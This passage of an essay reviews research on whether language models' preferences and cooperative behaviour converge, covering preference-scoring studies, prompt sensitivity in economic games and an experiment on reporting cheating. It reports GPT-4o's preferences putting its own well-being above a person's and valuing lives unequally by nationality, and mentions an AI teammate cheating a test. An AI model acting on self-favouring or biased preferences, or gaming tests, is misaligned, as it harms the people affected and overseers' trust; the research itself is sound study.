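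### Do preferences become more alike?

Another way to look for convergence is to ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome $x$ an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of a model choosing $x$ over $y$ was as close as possible to

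$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ scores one point more than $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better these scores described its choices. The largest models also had circular preferences, which can cost an agent money, less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models also had scores more similar to one another's. This is evidence of convergence, but the researchers suspect that it comes from overlapping training data. If so, it is weak evidence about intelligent agents that learned from something else.

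The preferences were not impartial either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Encouragingly, the preferences of more capable models gave less support to coercive power. But a model whose preferences weigh against coercion can still value some members of a network much more than others.

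*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested a wider range of models and had them choose between real tasks instead of imagined outcomes. It confirmed that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences. This makes them more like agents with definite goals, whatever those goals are.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. People usually try harder to get something they really want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do the same by offering them outcomes they had ranked highly as rewards for good work. In 8,400 comparisons, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake found no reliable improvement over work done for outcomes the models had ranked low.

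### From behaviour to final goals

Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are long out of date, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the newest that Affonso tested, also have successors. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are much more recent, but even they are no longer the strongest models available. Cooperation changed so much from one generation to the next at OpenAI and Google that we can't assume current models behave like earlier ones.

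Newer models wouldn't solve the more basic problem that the points in a game may not matter to them. GPT-5 Nano might defect because it interprets the prompt as a request to score as highly as possible, in which case its defections don't show that it is selfish. Another model might cooperate because its developer trained it to sound agreeable. Both could be following their interpretation of the user's wishes.

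Small changes in presentation can also have large effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 open models through well-known experiments 9,115 times. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A stable concern for others would not depend on which option came first. But presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or the set-up did so in 56 of 111.

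Many of these games also appear in the models' training data. To test whether the models were repeating familiar results, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the second player rejects it. In the new version, the second player got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. The others may have been imperfectly reproducing answers from their training data, or may not have been taking the payoffs into account at all.

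In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. It might value honest work for its own sake, or it might just be good at following instructions. Vaid's instructions always forbade cheating, so the result fits both explanations.
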